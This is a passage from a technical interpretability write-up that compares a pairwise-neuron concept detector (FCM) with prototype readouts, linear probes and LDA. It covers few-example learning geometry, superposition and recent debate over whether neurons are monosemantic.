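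People can learn a concept from a few labels, so they must be choosing from a far shorter list of candidate concepts, which they can only have learned by looking at the world without labels. Different people must also have similar lists, because two people who have never seen the same dog still agree on what the word "dog" covers. The candidates must therefore be patterns that show up in any large sample of dogs.

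A few labels can shorten such a list quickly. Suppose there are a million candidates, each covering 1% of all images and unrelated to the others. One image of a dog rules out 99% of the wrong candidates and leaves about 10,000. A second leaves about 100, and a third leaves about one. An image *without* a dog rules out only 1% of the wrong candidates, which helps explain how FCM can work so well without negative examples.

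Real candidate concepts are often related, though. Every dog is also an animal, so no number of dog examples will rule out "animal", but a single cat labelled "not a dog" will. "Dog on grass" remains possible until an example shows a dog indoors. A few positive examples are therefore much better at ruling out unrelated concepts than closely related ones.

One objection to the argument is that it's circular. To notice that dogs form a group, a learner has to compare animals by suitable properties, such as fur, barking and the shape of the face. Choosing these from endless possible properties seems to require already knowing about dogs. A common reply is that the choice hardly matters, because sorting animals by appearance, sound or genes gives much the same group. This is convincing for dogs, but less so for concepts that show up in only a few properties.

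The training task determines which properties a network's representation keeps. The maze agent had little use for keys, which may be why FCM did so badly on them. A few labels can therefore be enough, but a particular network may not represent the concept they label.

### Prototype readouts

*Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* (Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky, 2022) studies few-example learning with a simple readout. To distinguish coatis from numbats (two kinds of mammal), the readout averages the representations of a few images of each animal to form two prototypes. It then assigns a new image to the closer prototype.

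This is a linear readout, also known as a mean-difference probe. Its weights are the difference between the two prototypes, and its boundary lies halfway between them. Suppose the network has two neurons, with prototypes (4, 1) for coatis and (0, 3) for numbats. The weights are then w = (4, −2). At the halfway point, (2, 2), w·h = 4, so the bias is b = −4. A new image with h = (3, 2) scores 12 − 4 − 4 = 4, which is positive, so the readout labels it a coati. Comparing distances gives the same answer, since the squared distance is 2 to the coati prototype and 10 to the numbat prototype.

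FCM is closely related to the prototype readout. Dividing a pair's count by the number of examples gives the average of that pair's zeros and ones, so FCM in effect computes a prototype over the list of pairs, then keeps only the N largest entries. However, it has no second prototype for comparison and ignores the exact activations.

### A test on 1,000 new concepts

Sorscher and colleagues used ResNet50, an image network trained to recognize 1,000 kinds of things, such as bees and acorns. They froze it and selected 1,000 other concepts from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 500 images per concept. They tested the prototype readout on every pair of new concepts, using the 2,048 neurons of the last layer before the output.

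The readout was right 98.6% of the time on average with five examples of each concept, and 92.0% of the time with one. Guessing would give 50%. With five examples, the same kind of readout reached only 66% on the raw pixels and 56% on an untrained ResNet50. All the five-example tests used the same number of labels, so the large difference must come from the network's training.

These accuracies are for choosing between two concepts, which is much easier than choosing among all 1,000. With an average pairwise error of 1.4%, an image is, on average, closer to about 14 of the 999 wrong prototypes than to its own. These errors may be concentrated in a minority of difficult images, but high pairwise accuracy doesn't ensure high accuracy with many alternatives. FCM's task in the maze was different from both, since it had to distinguish doors from everything else.

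The concepts were also only partly new. ResNet50 had never learned the label "coati", but it had learned "badger" and "anteater", so its training had already favoured features that distinguish one mammal from another.

In another experiment, Sorscher and colleagues replaced the example images with the names of the concepts. They represented each name by a word vector, a list of numbers computed from how often words occur together in text. Using the 1,000 familiar concepts, they found a single combination of rotation, shift and rescaling that approximately matched each concept's word vector to the centre of its image representations. They then applied it to the word vectors of new concepts to get prototypes without any images of them.

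These prototypes gave an accuracy of 93.4%, slightly higher than with one example image. The readout had never received a picture of a coati, yet it could usually distinguish one from a numbat. This is strong evidence that the label mainly identifies a pattern the network has already learned to separate from others.

### Does the pretraining need labels?

ResNet50 learned from many labels, even if none were for the new concepts. If few-example learning depended on those labels, it would only move the need for labels to an earlier stage.

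In *Exploring internal representations of self-supervised networks*, Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi (2025) trained two networks of the same design on images from 50 categories. One learned from category labels, while the other learned without them using SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same picture and different representations to different pictures. They then built prototypes from ten images for each of 50 new categories and tested them on every pair of those categories. At its best layer, the SimCLR network was about 89% accurate, compared with about 90% for the network trained with labels.

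The new categories were less closely related to the old ones than in the ResNet50 test. Kataoka and colleagues assigned each of the dataset's category groups, such as large carnivores, entirely to either training or testing, so a network tested on wolves had not trained on bears or lions. However, the images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and a second label-free method, SimSiam, gave lower accuracy than SimCLR.

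Training without labels still involves human choices about which properties matter. SimCLR trains a network to represent altered copies of a picture alike, including recoloured and greyscale ones, which encourages the network to discard colour. A readout might then learn little from a few examples of "olive green", even though a few examples of "wolf" work well.

### The geometry of few examples

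Images of the same concept produce different representations, which form a cloud of points around a centre. A prototype is an estimate of that centre. With only one example the estimate is poor, but the readout still works.

Suppose the centres for coatis and numbats are one unit apart, and images typically lie one unit from their own centre. In two dimensions, the two clouds of images would overlap heavily. But if each cloud extends in many directions, the deviations of two random images from their centres are nearly at right angles to each other, so the squared distances add up. A new coati is then at a squared distance of about 1 + 1 = 2 from the coati example, and about 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 from the numbat example. The extra 1 is the squared distance between the centres, and it makes the coati example closer as long as the two distances don't fluctuate much.

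The theory of Sorscher and colleagues compares this gap with the size of the fluctuations. For concepts a and b, with m examples of each, the main terms of their signal-to-noise ratio are

SNRₐ = ½ × [S + (R_b²/Rₐ² − 1)/m] / √[1/(Dₐm) + O_b/m + Oₐ]

The error rate on new images of concept a is the share of a bell curve that lies more than SNRₐ standard deviations above its mean. This is 16% when SNRₐ is 1, 2.3% when it is 2 and 0.13% when it is 3.

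The *signal*, S, is the squared distance between the two centres divided by Rₐ², the squared radius of a's cloud. In the example above, S is 1. A larger signal means the concepts are further apart relative to the spread of a's images, which makes errors less likely.

The *bias*, R_b²/Rₐ² − 1, compares the sizes of the two clouds and is zero when they are equal. If b's squared radius is half of a's, the bias for images of a is −0.5. A new image of a is then at a squared distance of 2 from its own example and 2.5 from the other, so the gap is half what it would be with equal clouds. With 50 dimensions, a signal of 1 and no overlap, this raises the one-example error on a to about 4%, while errors on b become extremely rare. In the ResNet50 test, a one-example readout for two flowers correctly classified 87% of prairie gentian images but only 44% of plumbago images, which is worse than guessing.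 The bias shrinks as the number of examples grows.

The *dimension*, Dₐ, measures how many directions a's cloud extends in. It is the square of the sum of the squared radii, divided by the sum of their squares. If a cloud has squared radii of 4, 1 and 1 along three directions, its dimension is 6²/(16 + 1 + 1) = 2 rather than 3, because most of the variation is along the first direction. A higher dimension makes the distances more predictable, so it helps when there are few examples. With many examples, averaging has the same effect.

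The dimension is usually much lower than the number of neurons. It was about 35 for the concepts in ResNet50's 2,048-neuron layer, and a readout using only about 200 of these neurons did about as well as one using all of them. The maze agent's 256 neurons may therefore be enough for learning from a handful of examples.

Finally, the *signal–noise overlap*, Oₐ or O_b, measures how much a cloud extends along the line between the two centres. Suppose doors differ from windows mainly in height, but doors also vary a lot in height. The readout can then misclassify a short door as a window. If the signal is 1 and the radii are equal, as in the example, each overlap term is the share of that concept's variation that lies along this line.

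### What more labels can and cannot fix

The following table gives the errors that the formula predicts for a signal of 1 and clouds of equal size.

| Examples per concept | 50 dimensions, no overlap | 5 dimensions, no overlap | 50 dimensions, both overlap terms 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 13.2% | 14.3% |
| 2 | under 0.0001% | 5.7% | 10.6% |
| 5 | practically 0 | 0.6% | 7.8% |
| 20 | practically 0 | under 0.0001% | 6.2% |
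| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 5.7% |

For instance, with one example, 50 dimensions and no overlap, the ratio is 0.5/√(1/50), or about 3.5. If both overlap terms are 0.1, it falls to 0.5/√(0.02 + 0.1 + 0.1), or about 1.07.

An overlap of 0.1 is high for a cloud with 50 dimensions. If the variation were spread evenly, each direction would have 2% of it. But the dimension is a kind of average, so one direction can have up to 1/√50 of the variation, or about 14%. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024) point out in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* that this limit makes overlap small when the dimension is high.

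With one example, low dimension and high overlap cause about the same error. More examples eliminate the error from low dimension, but they only reduce the error from overlap to 5.7%. Going from one example to five lowers the error from overlap by 6.5 percentage points, and even unlimited further examples would lower it by only another 2.1.

A prototype readout uses only the two averages. More examples locate the centres more precisely, so the O_b term shrinks along with the bias and the dimension term. The Oₐ term remains because it comes from the new image, which can lie far from its own centre in the direction of the other concept. Even knowing the centres exactly doesn't prevent the resulting errors, although a readout that also uses the shape of the clouds can avoid some of them.

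Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a different mathematical model in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*. Their readout amounts to the mean-difference probe when positive and negative examples are equally common. In their model, the error due to low dimension disappears with more examples, but the error due to noise along the directions that matter for the task does not.

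A user can therefore use the learning curve to judge whether more labels are likely to help. If a prototype readout is right 92% of the time with five examples and 94% with twenty, labelling another thousand images is probably a waste of effort. Trying a different layer or kind of readout is more promising.

### Does the formula work on real networks and brains?

Although the theory simplifies the clouds to ellipsoids, it predicted the errors for pairs of new concepts in ResNet50 very well. Sorscher and colleagues also applied it to recordings from the visual cortex of macaques viewing 64 computer-generated objects. A five-example readout from 168 recording sites in a high-level visual area was 84% accurate, and the theory again predicted which pairs would be difficult.

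*Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2025) extended the test to humans, using brain scans of eight people who had each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. For 12 broad concepts, such as "food" and "vehicle", the signal-to-noise ratio predicted the error of five-example readouts very accurately. To cover more concepts, the researchers also used a network trained to predict the scans, which let them compare roughly a million pairs.

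The human data also show why the terms of the formula are hard to improve one at a time. Readouts from higher visual areas were more accurate mainly because the signal was larger. The dimension tended to fall as the signal rose, with a correlation of −0.86 between their averages across brain areas and network layers. In image networks, the improvement came from a rising dimension in the early layers, and a larger signal became the main cause only in the last layers. A higher dimension is therefore better only if everything else stays the same, which it usually doesn't.

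The exact dimensions in the brain are somewhat uncertain. Each point in a scan combines the activity of many neurons, so St-Yves and colleagues expect their estimates to be too low.

### Overlap in current networks

Training without labels does not directly reward small clouds, yet a few examples often work well with a network trained this way. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti, 2026) explains this by measuring a concept's variance only along the line between two centres, divided by the squared distance between the centres. During training, this ratio fell sharply for a wide range of label-free methods, even when the total variation stayed large. The remaining variation was mostly in directions that do little to make the two concepts harder to tell apart.

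In the formula of Sorscher and colleagues, the same quantity, V, fully determines the error that remains with unlimited examples. The signal-to-noise ratio approaches 1/(2√V) as the number of examples grows. In the table's last column, V is 0.1, which leaves an error of 5.7%. V would have to fall to about 0.046 to reduce that error to 1%.

In *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026) show how much of the error in a modern network comes from this kind of alignment. They used a prototype readout to sort images into 1,000 ImageNet classes, based on the representations of DINOv3, a vision network with 7 billion parameters that learned without labels. The prototypes came from about 1,300 images per class, so they were very close to the true centres. Average accuracy was 85.5%, and more labels could hardly have raised it.

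The researchers then split each image's representation into the centre of its class and a deviation from that centre. They applied the same random rotation to all the deviations in a class, and a different rotation to each class. This changes the directions in which a cloud extends, but not its size, its centre or the arrangement of its points. Accuracy rose to 100%. The errors therefore depended on how the deviations lined up with the class centres. The size of the clouds and the distances between the centres would have caused no errors by themselves.

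A cloud's size was also a poor guide to how difficult its class was. Among 89 classes with almost the same radius, accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 99.6%. Rotating the deviations brought accuracy to at least 99.9% in the other vision, audio and language networks for which the paper reports this test.

Some of the alignment helped. When Avidan and colleagues enlarged the deviations until the centres no longer mattered, accuracy fell only to 39.2%, compared with 0.1% for guessing, so the deviations contained information about the class. In 93% of the classes, they varied more along the direction of their own class's centre than along the direction of any other class's centre.

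The harmful alignment involved only a few rivals for each class. For an average class, one rival was the strongest competitor for more than half of the images, and about 14 rivals covered 90% of them. The main rivals of "leopard" included the snow leopard, the jaguar and the cheetah. Those of "king crab" included other crabs and "plate", presumably because photographs often show crabs served on plates. Someone who can label only a few negative examples would benefit from choosing them from these rivals, since a random sample of images will rarely include them.

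The results also suggest that the percentages in the table are somewhat optimistic. Sorscher and colleagues' formula assumes that fluctuations follow a bell curve, but Avidan and colleagues found that extreme deviations were more common than a bell curve predicts. Their own theory for many classes overestimated accuracy in every network they checked until they corrected for these extra deviations.

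You can rotate the deviations to diagnose errors but not to classify new images, because you would have to know an image's class to choose the rotation. A practical method has to estimate the harmful variation, which is difficult with one example per class because a single point has no spread. Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026), in *Knowledge Fermentation*, addressed this by pooling the variation across classes and unlabelled examples, which raised average one-example accuracy from 52.4% to 65.8%.

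## What does unique encoding require, and what happens without it?

Clay and colleagues write that FCM relies on a "unique and consistent encoding of the concept", but they don't define this formally. The phrase covers at least three conditions. The encoding of "door", for example, is consistent if every door activates the same pattern, and exclusive if nothing else does. The readout must also be able to detect the pattern, so for FCM it has to appear as pairs of active neurons.

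### A small failure of each kind

The toy definition from earlier consists of the pairs 1-2 (weight 3/7), 1-3 (2/7) and 2-3 (2/7), with a threshold of 0.4. Suppose that every window in the maze activates neurons {1, 2, 6}. Each window then has evidence of 3/7, or about 0.43, and FCM classifies it as a door. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would reject the windows, but it would also reject one of the three doors used to build the definition. That door, {1, 2, 4}, also has evidence of 3/7, so no threshold can separate it from the windows.

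Keeping all eight pairs from the examples would help a little. The door {1, 2, 4} would score 5/12 and the windows 3/12, but the door would score higher only because neuron 4 was active in one of the examples. A new door that activates neurons 1 and 2 plus an unfamiliar neuron would still score the same as a window.

Consistency fails if, for example, wooden doors activate {1, 2, 3} and metal doors activate {4, 5, 6}. With three wooden examples, two metal ones and N = 3, the pairs from wooden doors fill the definition, and every metal door scores 0. With N = 6, the pairs from both kinds of door fit, so wooden doors score 0.6 and metal doors 0.4.

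The settings of the maze experiments make this failure likely for any concept that has two separate patterns. A pattern of five neurons has ten pairs. Five examples can't split evenly between two kinds of door, so the more frequent kind among them fills all ten places and FCM misses the other kind. If both kinds are equally common in a balanced test and there are no false alarms, accuracy is 75%. The network has two perfect encodings in this case, but the result could easily be mistaken for a single noisy one.

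A larger N doesn't fully solve the problem, because the patterns share a total weight of 1. With five equally common patterns that have no pairs in common, each instance scores 0.2, which doesn't exceed the 20% threshold. The user can instead define each kind of instance separately and accept an image if any definition matches. Clay and colleagues in effect did this by treating the types of door as separate concepts. But this approach requires knowing the kinds in advance, which is hard for a concept like deception.

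Visibility can fail even if the network's activations always differ between two concepts. Suppose doors activate neurons 1 and 2 at a strength of 0.9, windows activate the same two neurons at 0.3, and both cut-offs are 0.2. FCM then records the same zeros and ones for both concepts. A linear probe that adds the two activations gets 1.8 for doors and 0.6 for windows, so it separates them easily. Conversely, in the earlier example of subject–verb agreement, pairs could detect a pattern that no weighted sum of the neurons could. Whether a concept has a unique encoding therefore depends on the readout as well as the network.

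Positive examples are enough to expose poor consistency, because the raw counts of the pairs will be low. Testing exclusivity also requires negative examples, and the result depends on which negatives are used. Clay and colleagues drew the 250 negatives for each concept from images of the other concepts, so the test for the door pattern is mainly whether a key or a time orb activates it, rather than whether a bare corridor does.

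### Extra activity never lowers the evidence

FCM's weights can't be negative, so activating another neuron never lowers the evidence. In the window example, neuron 6 is active for every window and inactive for every door in the examples. FCM can't use this excellent clue, but a linear probe fitted to a few labelled windows could, by giving neuron 6 a negative weight.

The same property prevents FCM from representing an absence. If adding a door to an image of an empty room only makes more neurons active, the new image gets at least as much evidence for "no door" as the original did, whatever the choice of examples, N or threshold. Clay and colleagues consider "no door" implicit when no door concept reaches its threshold. This is a reasonable workaround, but it accumulates the errors of all the door detectors. If four detectors each give a false alarm on 5% of images without doors, independently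 of one another, about 19% of those images won't count as "no door".

Images that activate more neurons are also more likely to cause false alarms. The maze agent had eight active neurons per frame on average, but the number ranged from 0 to 29. Under the earlier definition, which has ten equally weighted pairs among five neurons, an image with exactly eight of the 256 neurons active, chosen at random, passes the 20% threshold about 2 times in 10,000. With 29 active neurons, also chosen at random, it passes about 1.1% of the time, nearly 60 times as often. FCM does not correct for this.

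Some neurons also add little information to a pair. The agent's most active neuron was active in 55% of frames, so a pair that includes it is only slightly more specific than the other neuron alone.

### Why the neuron axes matter

Each neuron has its own axis in the representation space. Rotating the space about the origin leaves the distances between points unchanged. The prototypes rotate with the points, so a mean-difference probe computed after the rotation gives the same answers as before. A rotation R changes the probe's weights from w to Rw and a representation from h to Rh, and (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h.

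FCM is different because it treats each axis separately. The table shows a two-neuron representation before and after a 45-degree rotation. It assumes five bare walls for every door, window and key, which puts all the cut-offs between 0.17 and 0.36.

| Image | Activations | Active neurons | Activations after rotation | Active neurons after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | (1, 1) | 1 and 2 | (1.41, 0) | 1 |
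| Window | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.71, −0.71) | 1 and 2 |
| Key | (0, 1) | 2 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 2 |
| Wall | (0, 0) | none | (0, 0) | none |

Before the rotation, the pair 1-2 identifies doors perfectly. Afterwards, a door activates no pair, so FCM can't define "door". FCM also can't distinguish a window from a key, because it ignores the sign of the second activation. Rotating the representation back would fix both problems, so a rotation can help FCM as well as harm it.

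Rotation also leaves every term in Sorscher and colleagues' formula for few-example error unchanged, so a representation can have ideal geometry for a prototype readout and still be useless for FCM.

We have some reason to expect networks to line up concepts with neurons. A layer usually applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, for example by replacing negative values with zero. Rotating the values before this step would change what the network computes, so the neuron axes have a special role in training. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such functions do concentrate meaning in individual neurons, but only somewhat. It cites two neurons from the last layer before ResNet50's output, one that responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars and another that responded strongly to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking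 birds. Sorscher and colleagues' prototype readout did very well on this layer, so it evidently doesn't need easily interpreted neurons.

In language models, the neurons inside MLP blocks are a more promising place to apply FCM than the residual stream, which researchers often probe. The residual stream is a running list of numbers to which each block of the model adds its output. No nonlinear function acts on these numbers one at a time, so there is little reason for a concept to line up with any single one. MLP blocks do apply such a function to each of their neurons.

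### Superposition

Networks may also need to represent more concepts than they have neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, uses the term superposition for when a layer with n dimensions linearly represents many more than n features.

For example, two neurons can hold three features, A, B and C, if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only A is present, a linear readout scores 1 for A and −0.5 for the others, so it gets all three right. When B and C are both present, their directions sum to (−1, 0), and B and C each score only 0.5. The arrangement works best if features rarely occur together.

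The overlap is much smaller in a larger space. Two random directions in a space of 256 neurons typically overlap by about 1/16. If eight other features are active, a readout for one feature picks up noise of about √8/16, or 0.18, compared with a signal of 1. A linear probe usually works despite this noise.

Superposition makes individual neurons polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. As Barez and colleagues explain, if there are more feature directions than neurons, each neuron's axis has to partly align with several of them. This threatens exclusivity, but FCM has some protection because it uses pairs of neurons. If two concepts each have a pattern of five neurons chosen at random from 256, the chance that they share at least one pair is about 0.3%.

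The bigger risk comes from concepts that appear together. Suppose windows activate neurons {1, 6} and lamps activate {2, 5}. Neither set contains a pair from the toy definition of "door". But a room with a window and a lamp activates {1, 2, 5, 6}, which includes the pair 1-2, so the evidence for "door" is 0.43 and FCM reports a door. A linear probe can also add up partial matches this way, but it can offset them with negative weights on neurons 5 and 6.

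It's not clear how common superposition is in large models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* cites toy networks as proof that it occurs in at least some situations. Barez and colleagues describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and point out that polysemantic neurons could have other causes.

### Are neurons cleaner than researchers believed?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of those early examples. Cammarata presents the essay's thesis as a working hypothesis.

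Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements in architecture, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones used coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things in one neuron.

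One famous neuron in the original network responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, Cammarata now attributes this to a V shape they share.

Cammarata gives preliminary estimates for language models, based on Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The estimates count a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. These numbers depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. A neuron's job can also grow by association. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

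Even if these estimates are right, FCM as Clay and colleagues defined it would lose some of the benefit. It ignores the sign of an activation, so it merges the two poles even when each is clean. Treating each pole as a separate unit would fix this but would double the number of units.

FCM's cut-off may also be too low for such a model. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The study used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of its many specialised blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in those blocks to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of the neurons could be used to distinguish,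 with 95% accuracy, passages where a neuron fires from random text. Tigges and colleagues still found some polysemantic neurons.

Similarly, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for features as sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to split activity into interpretable parts.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. An MLP neuron always adds the same list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. They interpreted these lists with the "J-lens", a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) that identifies concepts a model is ready to put into words.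 They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

This helps us understand what neurons do, but FCM needs to identify the concept in a text from neurons' activity. One of Shone and Dunlap's examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the Gospel of John. Its output has one clear meaning, but its activity doesn't show whether the text is about hacking or the Bible. A method that defines "password cracking" by active neurons would need a second neuron to distinguish the two.

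*NeuronScope* (2026) also treats neurons as having several meanings on the input side. It groups the texts that activate a neuron and explains each group separately. For one neuron, the groups were words expressing a cause and ordinary uses of a preposition. These might be two meanings or two aspects of one, and choices like this affect Cammarata's percentages.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is the most direct reply to the sparsity findings. It tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons a model has to keep for each token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Tigges and colleagues used, the share was 12% when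 the test included the block that processes every token and ranked all the neurons together.

These shares are well above the 3% of neurons active in the maze agent. If 21.5% of neurons are active at random, the five-neuron definition from earlier passes the 20% threshold about 7% of the time. Someone using FCM on such a model would need a higher threshold or a stricter cut-off for activity. The test doesn't show that the neurons are hard to interpret, and inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the 90% estimate.

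*Media Monitor* also lists several sceptical reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings.

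For FCM, a clean neuron may not encode the user's concept. A single neuron for all cars is clean, but it can't distinguish a taxi from a police car. Likewise, the maze agent's difficulties with keys might be unrelated to superposition. A network can have clean neurons but no neuron or pair of neurons for an object it never learned to treat differently.

### Concepts that don't lie along one direction

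A concept may have a consistent encoding that isn't a single direction. For example, some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and lies in the plane of two neurons, with Monday at (1, 0) and each following day a seventh of a turn further around.

A linear probe has a flat boundary, which cuts the circle into two arcs, so it can pick out Wednesday, or the weekend, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday together. It also can't detect that a text mentions *some* day of the week if texts without one lie at the centre of the circle. The average of the seven days is the centre too, so the two prototypes coincide and a mean-difference probe has weights of zero. A readout that measures distance from the centre would solve the task perfectly.

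FCM has different problems with the circle. If half of the texts mention a day, both cut-offs are a little above 0.3. Tuesday, Thursday, Friday and Sunday then activate both neurons, while the other three days activate only one. Together, the two neurons would detect mentions of four of the seven days without any false alarms, as many as a linear probe can detect. But FCM can't distinguish those four days from each other, because they differ only in the signs and exact sizes of their activations. It therefore can't learn "Tuesday" from these two neurons, even though a linear probe can.

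A concept's direction can also depend on its role in a sentence. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) proposes that networks store each content together with a role, by multiplying every number in the content's list of numbers by every number in the role's list. Suppose the content "actor" is (1, 2), the role "subject" is (1, 0) and the role "object" is (0, 1). An actor as subject is then (1, 0, 2, 0), and an actor as object is (0, 1, 0, 2). These directions are at right angles, so a probe that learned only the first would score the second as 0.

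Zhang and McCoy tested this on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations and five verbs. Representations built with their formula explained over 90% of the variance in three models designed to represent sentences, and over 60% in three general language models. The results don't show how badly a probe would fail on ordinary text, because the sentences all had the same structure and the real directions aren't necessarily at right angles.

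If roles work this way, five examples that all have "actor" as the subject could produce a readout that misses actors in other positions. Adding examples with "actor" as the object would let a linear probe combine both directions. FCM would have the same problem as with wooden and metal doors, because the two roles might have to compete for its N places.

Redundant copies cause a subtler problem, because the labelled examples can't determine how to weight them. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 always have the same activation in the labelled examples. The weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) then give identical scores. If a new situation activates only neuron 2, the first set of weights misses the concept, the second detects it at full strength, and the third gives half the usual score. A mean-difference probe always weights identical copies equally, which makes it less likely to fail completely.

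A missing copy lowers FCM's score more than it would if the definition used single neurons instead of pairs. Suppose doors activate {1, 2} and a duplicate pattern, {4, 5}. If the definition contains all six pairs among these neurons, an image with only {1, 2} contains one of them and scores 1/6. With single neurons, it would score 1/2. The six pairs tie, so if N is only 3, the result depends on which three the program happens to choose.

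Shone and Dunlap found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of the neurons involved represent concepts related to the fact. So a readout may find one of several routes by which a model recalls something. This redundancy doesn't harm detection as long as all the routes are active together.

### What theory guarantees about few labels

If two neurons are identical, no number of labels can show which one a concept belongs to. In *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) work out what can be learned when the variables in a representation are sufficiently distinct.

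The paper's method has two stages. In the first, a network learns from unlabelled data to recover the hidden variables that generated it, such as an object's position or colour. The second uses labels only to match these variables with named concepts. The method mainly assumes that the first stage has succeeded, so that each concept depends on exactly one learned variable, apart from a change of scale or shape. This is a strict form of unique encoding, with one axis per concept. The paper also extends the method to concepts that depend on a group of variables.

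Recovering the hidden variables is the hard part. Existing methods have been proven to do this only with certain kinds of data, such as recordings over time or the results of interventions, or with assumptions about how the data arose. Clay and colleagues' curious agent does record what happens after its own movements, but they don't prove that its 256 neurons correspond to distinct variables in the maze.

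For the matching stage, Fokkema and colleagues use a linear regression with a penalty that pushes the weights of irrelevant variables towards zero. The variable with the largest remaining weight is the match. They prove that the weights will be within an error E of the truth, with high probability, if the number of labelled inputs n satisfies

n ≥ 64c²σ² [p + √(8p log(d/δ)) + 8 log(d/δ)] / E²

Here d is the number of variables, σ is the noise in the labels, and δ is the accepted chance of failure across all d concepts. Each variable enters the regression in p transformed versions. The constant c is at least 1 and grows with the correlation that the theorem allows between variables. E has to be smaller than half the true weight for the match to be correct.

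The formula depends on d only through its logarithm, so a longer list of candidates requires few extra labels. With p = 1, δ = 0.05, a true weight of 1, σ = 0.1 and correlations of up to 1/28, 256 variables require about 3,900 labelled inputs. Doubling the number of variables adds only about 8%. This supports the idea that labels can be few compared with the number of possible concepts, although 3,900 is far more than five. The formula gives a sufficient number of labels, and the method may need far fewer in practice.

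The correlation between any two variables in the labelled sample must also be below 1/14, or about 0.07, which rules out a handful of examples. With five inputs, two unrelated variables typically have a correlation of about 0.5 by chance. The typical chance correlation falls to 0.07 at around 200 inputs, but all the pairs among 256 variables are likely to stay below that only with several thousand inputs.

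The method can work even when the theorem's conditions are not met. Fokkema and colleagues report that, in tests on synthetic data and images, it was often more accurate than other models built around named concepts, even when the concepts were strongly correlated. They also found that it worked when the first stage had recovered the hidden variables imperfectly.

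## How does it compare with a standard linear probe?

FCM counts which neurons are active together, while a linear probe gives each neuron a weight. Different methods for choosing these weights behave quite differently when labels are scarce.

### A noisy neuron

Suppose a representation has two neurons, and half the images contain a door. Activations are centred on (0, 0) for images without a door and (2, 2) for images with one, so the class means differ by (2, 2). Within each class, each neuron's activation follows a bell curve around its mean, with a variance of 9 for neuron 1 and 0.25 for neuron 2.

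The mean-difference probe uses the weights (2, 2). The two centres score 0 and 8, which puts the boundary at 4. The variance of the score is 2² × 9 + 2² × 0.25 = 37, so its standard deviation is about 6.1. Each centre is 4/6.1, or 0.66, standard deviations from the boundary, so about 26% of the images fall on the wrong side.

Nearly all of this noise comes from neuron 1. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) reduces its influence by using the weights

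w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the positive and negative prototypes. Σ is the within-class covariance, a table of how much each neuron varies around its class average and how much each pair of neurons varies together. The neurons in the example vary independently, so the formula divides each neuron's difference by its variance. The weights are 2/9 ≈ 0.22 for neuron 1 and 2/0.25 = 8 for neuron 2, which is 36 times as large. Each centre is now 2.03 standard deviations from the boundary, and the error falls to about 2%.

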